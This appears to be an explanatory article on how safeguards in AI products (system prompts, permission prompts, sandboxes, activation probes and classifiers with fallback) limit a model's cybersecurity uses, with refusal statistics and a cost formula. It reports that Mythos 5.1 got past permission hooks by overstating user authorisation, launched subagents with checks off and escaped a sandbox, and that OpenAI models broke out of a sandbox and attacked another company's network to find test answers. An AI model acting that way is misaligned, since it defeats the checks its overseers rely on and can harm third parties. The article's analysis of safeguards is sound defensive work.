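# Whether safeguards on an AI product limit the security uses of the model beneath it

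## What it means to restrict a product and leave its model unchanged

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training the model on huge amounts of text and code. Almost everyone uses the model through a product (a chat application, a coding tool, or an API, which is a paid connection for programmers), and the company running the product controls what goes in and what comes out. A product-level safeguard is a restriction the company places on the product, such as a standing instruction, an automated filter, an identity check or a limit on what the user gets back. It doesn't change the weights or the abilities stored in them.

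This became pressing for computer security in 2026, because the leading models could now find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Most customers want such a model for ordinary programming, but some want it for defence and some would use it for crime. One answer is to sell the model unchanged and add safeguards that block dangerous uses. How well that works depends on how much of the dangerous ability users can still reach. The drawback is that the safeguards also block some honest security work.

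### One model, two products

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. Both have the same price. The accompanying technical document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes them as two configurations of one model and states that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights" as Mythos 5.

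Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 runs behind safety classifiers, which are separate automated checks for dangerous use. When they flag a request about hacking, the product sends it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. This is called a fallback. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that more than 95% of Fable sessions in its early data involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". The company also planned to offer biologists a version with the same weights, with the biology safeguards off and the security safeguards still on.

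Blocking tasks in a product does not remove abilities from the model beneath it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) correctly describes two products built on one underlying model. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mistakes the blocked product for a weaker model, although the article itself correctly describes a version of Mythos with security tasks blocked. The distinction matters because a user who gets past Fable's safeguards has access to Mythos's abilities, whereas no user can get an ability out of a model that lacks it.

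Anthropic has kept the scheme for later releases. Its November 2026 product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Mythos 5.2's scores in the cybersecurity rows of the benchmark table's Fable 5.2 column.

### What attackers and defenders ask for

Suppose an online shop shows customers their invoices at a web address that ends in the invoice number. The site checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. A tester who opens two accounts, logs in to one and sees the other's invoice has a proof of concept, the smallest demonstration that the flaw is real. A script that runs through all the numbers and saves every customer's name and address is an exploit, working code that makes use of the vulnerability. If the shop hires a firm to attack its site within agreed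 limits and report which attacks succeeded, the firm is doing a penetration test.

The shop's own engineer would paste the code into an AI model and ask whether one customer could see another's data. A thief who had got hold of the code would ask the same thing, possibly in the same words. The engineer would then want a proof of concept, partly to convince colleagues, who are slow to act on warnings that may be false alarms, and partly to test the repair. The penetration tester would want the full exploit, to show the client how much data is at stake. So at every step, someone has a legitimate use for what the thief wants. The legitimate users differ from the thief in permission and intent, but the code shows neither, and the thief can give the model the same explanation the engineer would.

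Anthropic said it made Fable's safeguards broad partly because of dual-use queries, which help security professionals but could be dangerous in the hands of malicious actors.

Some requests are more likely to be defensive, and others offensive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from July 2026, distinguishes between looking for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, and looking for them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software. Defenders usually have the source code of their own systems and attackers often do not, so Anthropic treats work on source code as mostly defensive and work on binaries as mostly offensive. These are only tendencies, because attackers can also read open-source code and, as Anthropic acknowledges, people sometimes examine binaries for innocent reasons.

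### Three places for a limit

A company that wants to keep exploits from people who would misuse them can change what the model is able to do, what it is trained to refuse, or the product around it. If someone asks for the invoice-stealing script, a model without the ability would try and fail, while a model trained to refuse would decline even though it could write the script. With a product-level safeguard, the model itself may not refuse, but the product blocks the request before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user.

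A model learns to refuse requests late in training, when the developer teaches it how to behave, after it has acquired most of its knowledge. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, as the model's abilities are, but it is separate from them. Anthropic mentions that "helpful-only" versions of its models exist during training, which have the same knowledge as the finished model but no safeguards.

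Anthropic (2026) measured this habit without the extra protections of its products. It gave each model 61 security-related requests that break the company's rules, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each request ten times. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, both improvements on the 66.6% and 88.7% of its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the forbidden requests and Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%.

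That last figure is a little surprising, since Mythos is the version for security work. Anthropic lifts the layer around the model for Mythos customers, but the model's own refusals remain. They are not a strong barrier, though. A refusal rate of 88.5% over 610 runs means that about 70 runs went ahead, and about 116 did for Opus 5.5. The averages don't show whether the same few requests get through every time or most requests get through occasionally, in which case an attacker would only need to repeat a refused request.

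Where a company puts a safeguard also affects how easily it can change that safeguard later. An engineer can loosen a product-level safeguard, or set it differently for each customer, without retraining the model. If the model itself lacks an ability, nobody can switch it on for a particular customer, such as a hospital's security team. But a product-level safeguard protects only the product. If someone steals the model's weights, or the developer publishes them for anyone to download, the copy does not include the safeguard. It does include any refusals trained into the model, but whoever has the weights can train those away.

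### Taking the ability out of the model

In theory, the safest course is a capability-level restriction, which means keeping the dangerous ability out of the model's weights altogether. Developers have two main techniques for this. In data filtering, they remove documents on the unwanted subject, such as collections of exploit code, before training starts. In unlearning, they adjust the weights of a finished model so that it performs worse on material it should forget and as well as before on material it should retain. A milder option is to leave security tasks out of the large sets of automatically scored tasks that developers use to improve models.

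All of these work best when the unwanted knowledge is separable from the rest, and security knowledge mostly isn't. A model that can write the shop's missing check understands what goes wrong without it. Turning a crash into an exploit, like debugging, takes close reading of unfamiliar code, reasoning about what the computer's memory holds, and a long run of experiments and corrections. A filter that removed every document on how software breaks would also remove bug reports, explanations of repairs and guides to secure programming. In unlearning, the material to forget would overlap heavily with the material to retain.

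Anthropic still tried to hold down security skill while other skills rose when it trained Claude Opus 4.7. In its April 2026 release announcement, it wrote that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". It did not describe the method or report a measured effect, so the evidence has to come from the test scores.

*Two Red Bars*, a blog post based on Anthropic's launch chart, reports that the score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, rose by 10.9 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, while the score on CyberGym fell by 0.7. CyberGym contains 1,507 tasks in which a model gets a rough description of a known vulnerability and must reproduce it. These results are consistent with a modestly successful differential reduction, since programming improved while security barely changed. But scores also sometimes drop for no intended reason. The same chart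 shows a fall of 4.4 points on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and Anthropic mentioned no attempt to make the model worse at that.

Another test points the other way. Anthropic gives a model a set of crashes that an earlier Claude model found in version 147 of the web browser Firefox (Mozilla has since repaired the flaws), along with the browser's JavaScript engine, without the outer protections of a real browser. The model must turn a crash into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Opus 4.7 system card on the blog thezvi, reports that full exploits remained rare, at 1.2% of attempts against 0.8% for Opus 4.6, but partial successes rose from 22.8% to 45.2%. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the effort kept the model from becoming even better at writing exploits or had very little effect, without a version of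 Opus 4.7 that the company trained in the same way but without the experiment.

Later evidence on the milder option is clearer. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it deliberately avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on security tasks, and that Opus 5 still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable in general. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced 22 full exploits in 250 attempts on the Firefox test, while Opus 5 produced 131. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the count of complete exploits rose from 2 to 99.

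Leaving the practice out seems to have made Opus 5 weaker at exploitation. Mythos 5 made 221 full exploits on the Firefox test and 132 on ExploitBench. In OSS-Fuzz, an Anthropic test, the model has to find flaws in open-source projects without hints and then exploit them. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found flaws in almost the same share of targets (79.4% and 80.0%), but Mythos 5 built 13 complete exploits and Opus 5 built 4. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 in general intelligence, so a difference in training is a plausible reason for the gap in exploitation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also differ in other ways that could contribute to it.

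It is doubtful that the gap offers much protection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried Opus 5 on simulated company networks with common real-world weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Opus 5 completed one of these simulations in 8 of 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 had completed it in 6 of 10. The institute judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks once they had a foothold inside. The gap between the product lines also closed for a time. On CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, Anthropic's November figures are 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, though Mythos 5.2 has since reached 76.3%.

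Withholding practice from a model may delay its ability to exploit flaws, but has little effect on its ability to find them. Until someone publishes better results for filtering training data or unlearning in this field, a company that wants to sell a first-rate programming model has to assume that the model can also hack capably, and put most of the restrictions in the product.

### How much a safeguard takes away

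A simple yardstick makes the effect of such a restriction easier to think about. It is an aid, not a published measure. Take one particular task and one particular user, and let

- F be the success rate of the unrestricted model,
- P the success rate of the restricted product,
- A the success rate of the best alternative the user can get.

A sensible user picks the better of the restricted product and the alternative. The safeguard therefore removes

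F − max(P, A).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the full model succeeds at a task 88% of the time, the restricted product 9% and the best rival tool 20%. A user blocked by the restricted product will turn to the rival tool, so the safeguard lowers their success rate by 88 − 20 = 68 percentage points. Comparing only the full model with the restricted product would give 79 points and overstate the effect.

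Under this formula, the amount a safeguard removes can change even when the safeguard doesn't. If a competitor releases a tool that succeeds 60% of the time, the safeguard removes only 0.28. If someone finds a way around the safeguard and P rises to 0.80, it removes only 0.08. P also depends on effort, so with the same safeguard it is lower for a user who gives up at the first refusal than for one who spends a month on the problem.

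The formula also has no term for intent. If an attacker and a defender want the same task done and have the same alternatives, the safeguard makes each of them lose 0.68. A company can make their losses differ only by making P differ between people. Verified access does this by giving looser safeguards to users who prove who they are and what work they do. Sometimes the defender loses more, because A can be higher for the attacker. A bank's security team, for example, may have rules against sending its code to an unknown provider, and a criminal has no such rules.

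Real figures exist for parts of the formula. In its launch announcement, Anthropic showed Fable 5 making no progress on security tests, but it ran them in a mode that blocks flagged requests outright. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, and the system card has no separate scores for that arrangement. Anthropic reasoned there that Fable 5 performs nearly the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers fired consistently across all its security tests. On that reasoning, the scores of Mythos 5 can stand for F, and those of Opus 4.8 for P.

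| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |
| Find a flaw without hints (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 |
| Turn a known crash into a full exploit (Firefox 147) | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |

The safeguard matters a great deal for writing exploits but not much for reproducing flaws that somebody has already described. Axios wrote that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives, which is roughly true for full Firefox exploits but not for the other two tasks.

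These differences are rough. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, so an ordinary customer may get less out of it than the table suggests, which would make the true differences larger. A better rival product would make them smaller, but the strongest rival in Anthropic's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse than Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench. The middle row is also uncertain because Anthropic's later card, for Opus 5, gives Opus 4.8's result on OSS-Fuzz as 38.5%, while the earlier card gives 61.5%. The two numbers add up to 100, so one of them is probably the share of failures, printed by mistake. If 38.5% is correct, the difference is 41.5 points.

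The yardstick also helps explain why Anthropic later in the year dropped Fable 5's block on looking for vulnerabilities in source code, starting with the next version, Fable 5.1. From July 24, 2026, while Fable 5 still had the block, any customer could use Opus 5 for this task, and Opus 5 was within a point of Mythos 5 at finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz. For source code, then, A had risen almost to F, so the block denied attackers almost nothing but still hindered programmers who wanted to check their own work.

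## Instructions and permissions built into coding tools

The lightest product-level safeguards are written instructions to the model and requests for the user's approval. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program for working on software, use both. Claude Code is a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory and passes on its output. It runs on the programmer's own computer, while the model runs on a provider's servers.

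### From request to action

Suppose the online shop's engineer opens Claude Code in the shop's code folder and asks whether one customer can see another's invoices. Claude Code sends the model this question with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of it. It also sends descriptions of the tools the model may use, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. These descriptions make up most of the text; *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counts 851 lines of them in the September 2025 version, compared with 169 lines of system prompt.

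The model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool. Here it would probably request the file that serves invoices. The harness opens the file and sends back the contents, and the model makes its next request. To prove the flaw, it would eventually request to run a command that logs in as a test customer and fetches someone else's invoice. An instruction about security work affects how the model writes these replies, along with the rest of its input, and the model may or may not follow it.

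Permissions are firmer than instructions because the harness enforces them, checking each tool request against a set of rules before acting on it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a few read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, run without approval. By default, the harness asks the user before running other commands. Anthropic expects people to tire of this, so users can list safe commands that need no approval, and a mode called Accept Edits approves file changes automatically. Users can also turn on a sandbox, which makes the operating system restrict the files and network addresses that a command can reach.

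The sandbox matters because approval is a weak limit by itself. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic said that Claude Code could write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders, and called this "a clear security boundary". In the current version, Anthropic explains that the boundary is a permission prompt, so a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

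These measures protect the engineer from the tool. They might stop a mistaken command from deleting the shop's database, and they help against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions to the model in a web page or file it will read. But they don't protect the shop from a thief using the tool, because the thief answers the permission prompts and decides whether to turn on the sandbox. An employer can set the permissions for its own staff, but that doesn't restrict a thief working alone.

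The protection has gaps even against accidents. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission hooks, which are custom checks that run before an action, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started subagents, helper copies of itself, with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

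The security writer Bruce Schneier describes a worse case at OpenAI in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could write exploits, with their safety filters off and a sandbox cutting them off from the internet. The models broke out of the sandbox and attacked the network of another AI company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers to the test. Because a sandbox is itself software, a model that is good at finding software flaws may find one in it.

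### The security instructions in Claude Code

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, but parts of it are visible while the tool runs, and several users have posted copies. The copies show that the prompt's security instructions changed considerably during 2025.

Anthropic told the model to "assist with defensive security tasks only", according to a copy of the prompt posted by July 2025 (iainlane, *Claude Code system prompt*, 2025). The model was to refuse to create, modify or improve code that someone might use maliciously. It could still analyse security, explain vulnerabilities, and write defensive tools and rules for detecting attacks.

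Anthropic had replaced this with a longer instruction by December 9, 2025, the date of the copy in *Claude Code System Prompt*. Anthropic now told the model to help with authorised security testing, defence, education and capture-the-flag contests, where people practise hacking on purpose-built systems. The model was to refuse requests for destructive techniques, mass targeting, attacks that overload a service, tampering with software that others will install, and evading detection for malicious purposes. For dual-use work such as developing exploits, testing passwords or controlling machines after a break-in, Anthropic required "clear authorization context", such as a penetration test or security research. A copy from early 2026, *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, has the same wording.

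Taken literally, the old instruction ruled out legitimate work such as the penetration tester's script for copying the shop's invoices, and perhaps even the engineer's small proof of concept, because a thief could use either. The new instruction allows both if the user has permission. That is a better rule, but the model can't check whether a user who claims to have permission really does.

Models vary in how readily they accept unverifiable claims of authorisation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts them somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model from June 2026, was at times more receptive than its predecessor to sympathetic explanations, such as authorised red-teaming (a test attack that the owner has agreed to). Anthropic saw this in tests about elections, where the resulting answers gave no meaningful help with doing harm, but in security the answer might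 be a working exploit.

Some of the most useful help with security work looks like ordinary programming help. SpecterOps' *Leveling Up Secure Code Reviews with Claude Code* (2026) describes a penetration tester's use of the tool with a system prompt written for code review. Asking the model to find vulnerabilities produced long lists of findings, most of them false alarms. The tester found it more useful to have the model explain how an application worked and add security notes that a human could accept or reject. An instruction could hardly forbid explaining code without ruining the tool for ordinary programming, so an attacker with the same code can get the same explanation.

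### Refusals inside Claude Code

Anthropic's system cards include a test called "Malicious use of Claude Code", which runs 61 forbidden and 61 permitted requests ten times each. The forbidden set includes malware, code for flooding a website with traffic, and software for monitoring people without their consent. The permitted set includes scanning a network and analysing the results of a penetration test.

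In these tests, the model has Claude Code's usual tools. In the cards for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it also applied the Claude Code system prompt, but not the extra safeguards a customer might encounter, such as classifiers. The scores therefore measure the combined effect of the model's trained refusals and the tool's instructions. The results for Mythos 5 also hold for Fable 5.

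| Model | Forbidden requests refused, June 2026 | Forbidden requests refused, September 2026 | Permitted requests completed, June 2026 | Permitted requests completed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | – | 97.33% | – |
| Mythos Preview | 96.21% | – | 89.16% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | – | 94.84% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 90.7% | 99.64% | 99.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 90.7% | 91.55% | 96.9% |
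| Opus 5 | – | 83.6% | – | 99.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 90.3% | – | 98.4% |

The June figures in Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 show how caution can leave honest users without help. Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, let through about 23 of 610 forbidden runs but failed to help in about 66 of the permitted ones. Mythos 5 let through about 59 and failed to help in about 2. Which model did better depends on how much harm the extra 36 forbidden runs could do, which the test doesn't measure.

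Small differences in the table mean little. Sonnet 5's score on permitted requests rose by more than five points between June and September, although no new Sonnet 5 was released. Anthropic attributes such shifts to updates to the evaluation. Opus 5's lower refusal rate is harder to explain this way, because it comes from the same September test as the rates of about 90% beside it. The lower rate amounts to about 100 forbidden runs out of 610.

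Neither card includes results for the same test without the system prompt, so it is unclear how much the instructions contribute. They might account for a good part of the refusals, or for almost none if training has already taught the model to refuse requests for malware.

Anthropic does make this comparison in other fields, where a system prompt can have a large effect. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API without a system prompt. It did so 94% of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat application, which has safety instructions in its prompt. The figures for Sonnet 5 were 63% and 90%. However, the prompt did not improve responses in similar conversations about elections, where 90% were appropriate without it and 88% with it.

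The difference may lie in how closely the instructions match a particular failing. Before the launch of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's experts noticed that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping. They added a passage to the claude.ai prompt to steer it away from this, which partly solved the problem. A company may later move such a correction into training. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, some quick fixes in Claude Code's earlier prompts disappeared in version 2.0, apparently because the new model no longer needed them.

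These results provide little evidence about a determined attacker, because someone who wants an exploit has a reason to get rid of the system prompt and the people in the self-harm conversations did not.

### The same model in another harness

A programmer can also reach the model through the API and write their own harness or use one from another company. Claude Code's security instructions, permission prompts and sandbox are then absent, though the new harness may have its own versions. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic encourages API developers to adopt prompts like those on claude.ai for users in distress, but developers can ignore this advice.

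Whoever builds a new harness writes its system prompt, which can also encourage harmful behavior. Anthropic tests whether a harmful system prompt can lead a model to misbehave, and Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on this than Sonnet 4.6. Trained refusals still apply in any harness, but the 90% refusal rates above come from tests with Anthropic's own instructions in place and may not hold without those instructions.

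For a user willing to switch harnesses, F − max(P, A) measures how much Claude Code's security instructions reduce the model's success rate. F is the model's success rate in Claude Code without the instructions, P is its rate with them, and A is the rate the same user gets from the same model in the best alternative harness. The reduction cannot exceed F − A, even if the instructions bring P down to zero. If, hypothetically, the model would succeed at a task 80% of the time in Claude Code without the instructions and 70% of the time in the alternative, the instructions can remove at most 10 percentage points. If the alternative is as good as Claude Code without the instructions, they remove nothing.

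For a user who stays with Claude Code, the instructions can remove the whole difference between F and P. These users include people with no wish to attack anyone, such as a student who asks for a scanning script without realising that it would hit thousands of strangers' machines. They may also include some who would misuse the tool if it were easy but won't go to any trouble. The instructions are therefore useful as a default, but they can't restrict anyone who is willing to change tools.

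How much a user loses by switching harnesses depends on how much the harness contributes to the result. Schneier considers the model and the harness the two important parts of an AI agent, and thinks the harness holds the controls as well as much of the ability. Schneier argues that smaller, cheaper open-source models in more sophisticated harnesses can equal the leading models. The main example is the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller model and a better harness to reproduce Anthropic's results in finding vulnerabilities. Schneier concludes from this, and from the release of strong models that anyone can download, that all attempts to control these abilities are futile.

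If Schneier is right about the harness, an attacker who left Claude Code for a poor one would be at a disadvantage, though probably not much of one for long. A harness is ordinary software, far cheaper to build than a leading model, and coding models can help write it.

The Aisle example is about finding flaws, however, and writing exploits seems to depend more on the model. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but built far fewer complete exploits. Schneier gives no example of a harness making up for such a difference, so which model an attacker can access still matters for writing exploits.

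Schneier also uses "harness" for everything between the user and the model. This obscures the fact that users of closed models like Claude can replace the software on their own computers but not the checks on the provider's servers. Fable 5's classifiers are among those server-side checks, and they apply to the API as well. According to Anthropic (2026), when a classifier flags an API request, the API by default blocks it and returns the reason, regardless of which software sent it.

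## Classifiers that block or reroute security requests

Whichever harness sends a request, Fable 5's classifiers check it on Anthropic's servers, in up to two stages.

### One request through Fable 5's safeguards

Suppose the penetration tester hired by the online shop asks Fable 5 for a script that runs through all the invoice numbers and saves every customer's details. As Fable 5 processes the request, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal activations, which it uses to produce its reply. Anthropic screens these activations with a probe, a small automated check trained to detect patterns that tend to accompany dangerous requests.

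In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations. The developer finds the w's and b by training the probe on conversations labelled harmful or harmless. A high score means the activations resemble those from the harmful conversations.

A probe takes little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway, so Anthropic can apply it to all of Fable 5's traffic. But every model needs its own probe. Anthropic had to train a new one for a public contest in which people attacked similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, though it could reuse the rest of the system.

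If the probe flags the tester's request, the request goes to an LLM classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained to classify such conversations. The classifier takes far more computing to run than the probe, but it only handles traffic the probe flags. The system then combines both outputs to decide whether to block.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic began with a collection of exchanges that break its rules on hacking. It added variants that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and then repeatedly added new attacks from its automated red-teaming programs. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model takes many steps by itself, because it thinks these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

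If the checks let the tester's request through, Fable 5 answers it. Otherwise, the result depends on the product. In the web, desktop and mobile applications, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice saying so. The API blocks the request by default, but Anthropic lets programmers turn on an automatic fallback or write their own code to send the request to another model. In some other Claude products, the fallback is always on.

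Classifiers can also flag an attempt late. Anthropic ran Fable 5's classifiers on 410 attempts at ExploitBench, the set of vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and they flagged 407. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, or steps of the model's work, out of a maximum of 300. One plausible reason is that the first steps of writing an exploit, such as reading the code and reproducing the crash, look like debugging. 10a Labs, which tested the classifiers for Anthropic, found that they responded to the wider pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared.

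### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for its coding tool, Codex. According to its *Cyber Safety* help page, as of May 2026, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords. It also used classifiers to look for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at security work. The newest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice when this happened, and OpenAI was about to add the notice to its other products.

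The main difference from Fable 5 was that OpenAI's checks applied largely to accounts, while Anthropic's fallback applies to the flagged request. Codex users who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by joining a verified-access programme. OpenAI acknowledged that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check individual requests in most cases.

Checking accounts has an advantage against someone who spreads an attack over many innocent-looking requests, because suspicion can build up across them. But false flags also add up. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, and a single flag is enough to restrict the account, a programmer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of losing access (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Requiring more flags would make that chance much lower, but OpenAI did not publish how many it took to restrict an account.

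OpenAI seems to have kept separate versions of GPT-6 for ordinary and security work. Anthropic's November 2026 comparison lists OpenAI's security score under GPT-6 Cyber and its other scores under GPT-6 Astra. Having a security version doesn't establish whether OpenAI still sends flagged GPT-6 Astra requests to an older model, or which one.

### What Anthropic means to block

In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories:

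| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay; getting past antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; penetration testing | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
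| Benign use | Repairing a known flaw; analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers far more than it helps defenders, though it admits that defenders regularly do some of this work too. For example, a firm that stages a realistic attack for a client may need to evade the client's antivirus software. Anthropic prohibits this anyway because the potential harm is high and real attackers do it very often.

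Security professionals routinely do high-risk dual-use work, but the classifiers can't identify which users have permission to do it. Anthropic therefore intends to block it for every Fable 5 customer, including penetration testers.

Some of the distinctions are subtle. Analyzing malware to learn how it works counts as benign and debugging malware is prohibited, but a user can start either task by pasting in the same malicious code.

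The shop's engineer only wants to know whether one customer can see another's invoices, but this is a request to find a vulnerability. Anthropic aims to block such requests only when they are "high-uplift", meaning that other widely available models could not find the flaw. The missing invoice check is a common mistake that many models would notice, so the engineer should get an answer. Fable 5 should not find the very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify.

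Anthropic says it permits the rest because finding flaws is essential to defence, and because security specialists have long held that defenders gain more than attackers when someone reports a flaw responsibly. It acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch, and says this is why it blocks the automatic writing of exploits.

The rule follows the same reasoning as the formula F − max(P, A), since blocking what other models can do hinders an attacker very little. As those models improve, the rule should cover fewer flaws.

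This rule is hard for a classifier to apply, though. When the engineer pastes in the code, nobody knows yet whether it contains an obvious flaw, a subtle one or none. The classifier has to predict this from the kind of software involved, or wait and intervene when the model seems close to finding a subtle flaw. A mistake can either expose subtle flaws or block ordinary code reviews. Anthropic leaned towards blocking, so its classifiers stop a large fraction of low-risk requests that the company would prefer to allow.

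For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced this test with a distinction between source code and compiled binaries. The new rule is easier to apply because the material in the request usually shows which one the user has. But it no longer protects against high-uplift vulnerability finding in source code, where Fable 5.1 may now look for subtle flaws as well as obvious ones.

Whether that matters depends on how many flaws Fable 5.1 can find that other models miss. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of attempts, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which was already on general sale, so there was no sign of an advantage. However, OSS-Fuzz is a weak basis for ruling one out. The research organisation Epoch AI, writing about the earlier Mythos Preview, pointed out that every benchmark for finding flaws in source code was saturated, meaning the best models scored too close to the top to be told apart.

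There may be a gap between the models on a newer test, CVE Rediscovery, where Anthropic reports scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Its name suggests that the test measures whether a model can find flaws already in the public CVE catalogue.

### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier of this kind gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. In practice, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, because an attacker and a security engineer can send the same words, so no threshold separates the two groups without mistakes. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

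Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, partly because it could release the model sooner with cautious classifiers than with precise ones.

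Even a very good classifier raises many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that users send 100,000 requests about security and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and flags 10% of the harmless ones will raise 99 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alarm in 102 is correct.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is

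pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

When p is small, f affects this share much more than c does. Raising c from 99% to 100% in the example would add one correct alarm, while cutting f from 10% to 5% would remove 4,995 false ones.

This is a good reason to use two checks in a row. Suppose the probe performs as in the example and passes its 10,089 flagged requests to the LLM classifier, which also flags 98% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The system then blocks about 97 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, so roughly one block in six is correct. The LLM classifier reads only a tenth of all requests, but three harmful requests get through, compared with one when the probe is used alone.

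Suppose the developer could instead use a single check with a higher threshold, which would catch 90% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones. It would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The lower threshold would stop nine more harmful requests and 8,991 more harmless ones, or 999 harmless for each harmful one. It is worth using only if those nine harmful requests would each do, on average, more than 999 times as much damage as a false alarm.

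It is easy to believe that missing a harmful request is worse than blocking a legitimate one when the request is for a working exploit against a popular browser, but less so when it is for help scanning a few public websites. The more a model can do for an attacker, the more damage each missed request can cause, so it makes sense for a stronger model to have a wider safety margin. Fallback also supports a wider margin, because a user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer.

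Anthropic also chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1, citing the model's greater security skill, but expected far fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. False positives can fall despite a wide margin because permitting searches for flaws in source code removes many requests from the group the classifier is supposed to stop. A classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests also raises fewer false alarms while catching the same share of harmful ones.

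There are no public figures for p, so nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation for Fable. Anthropic says its safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers sessions on every subject, most of them unrelated to security. It also counts flags for biology and for attempts to copy the model.

More is known about c. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on a set of harmful examples that Anthropic drew from the prohibited and high-risk categories. Those examples were fixed, and someone who can keep rewording a request until it passes is harder to block. After one reported bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new version blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases".

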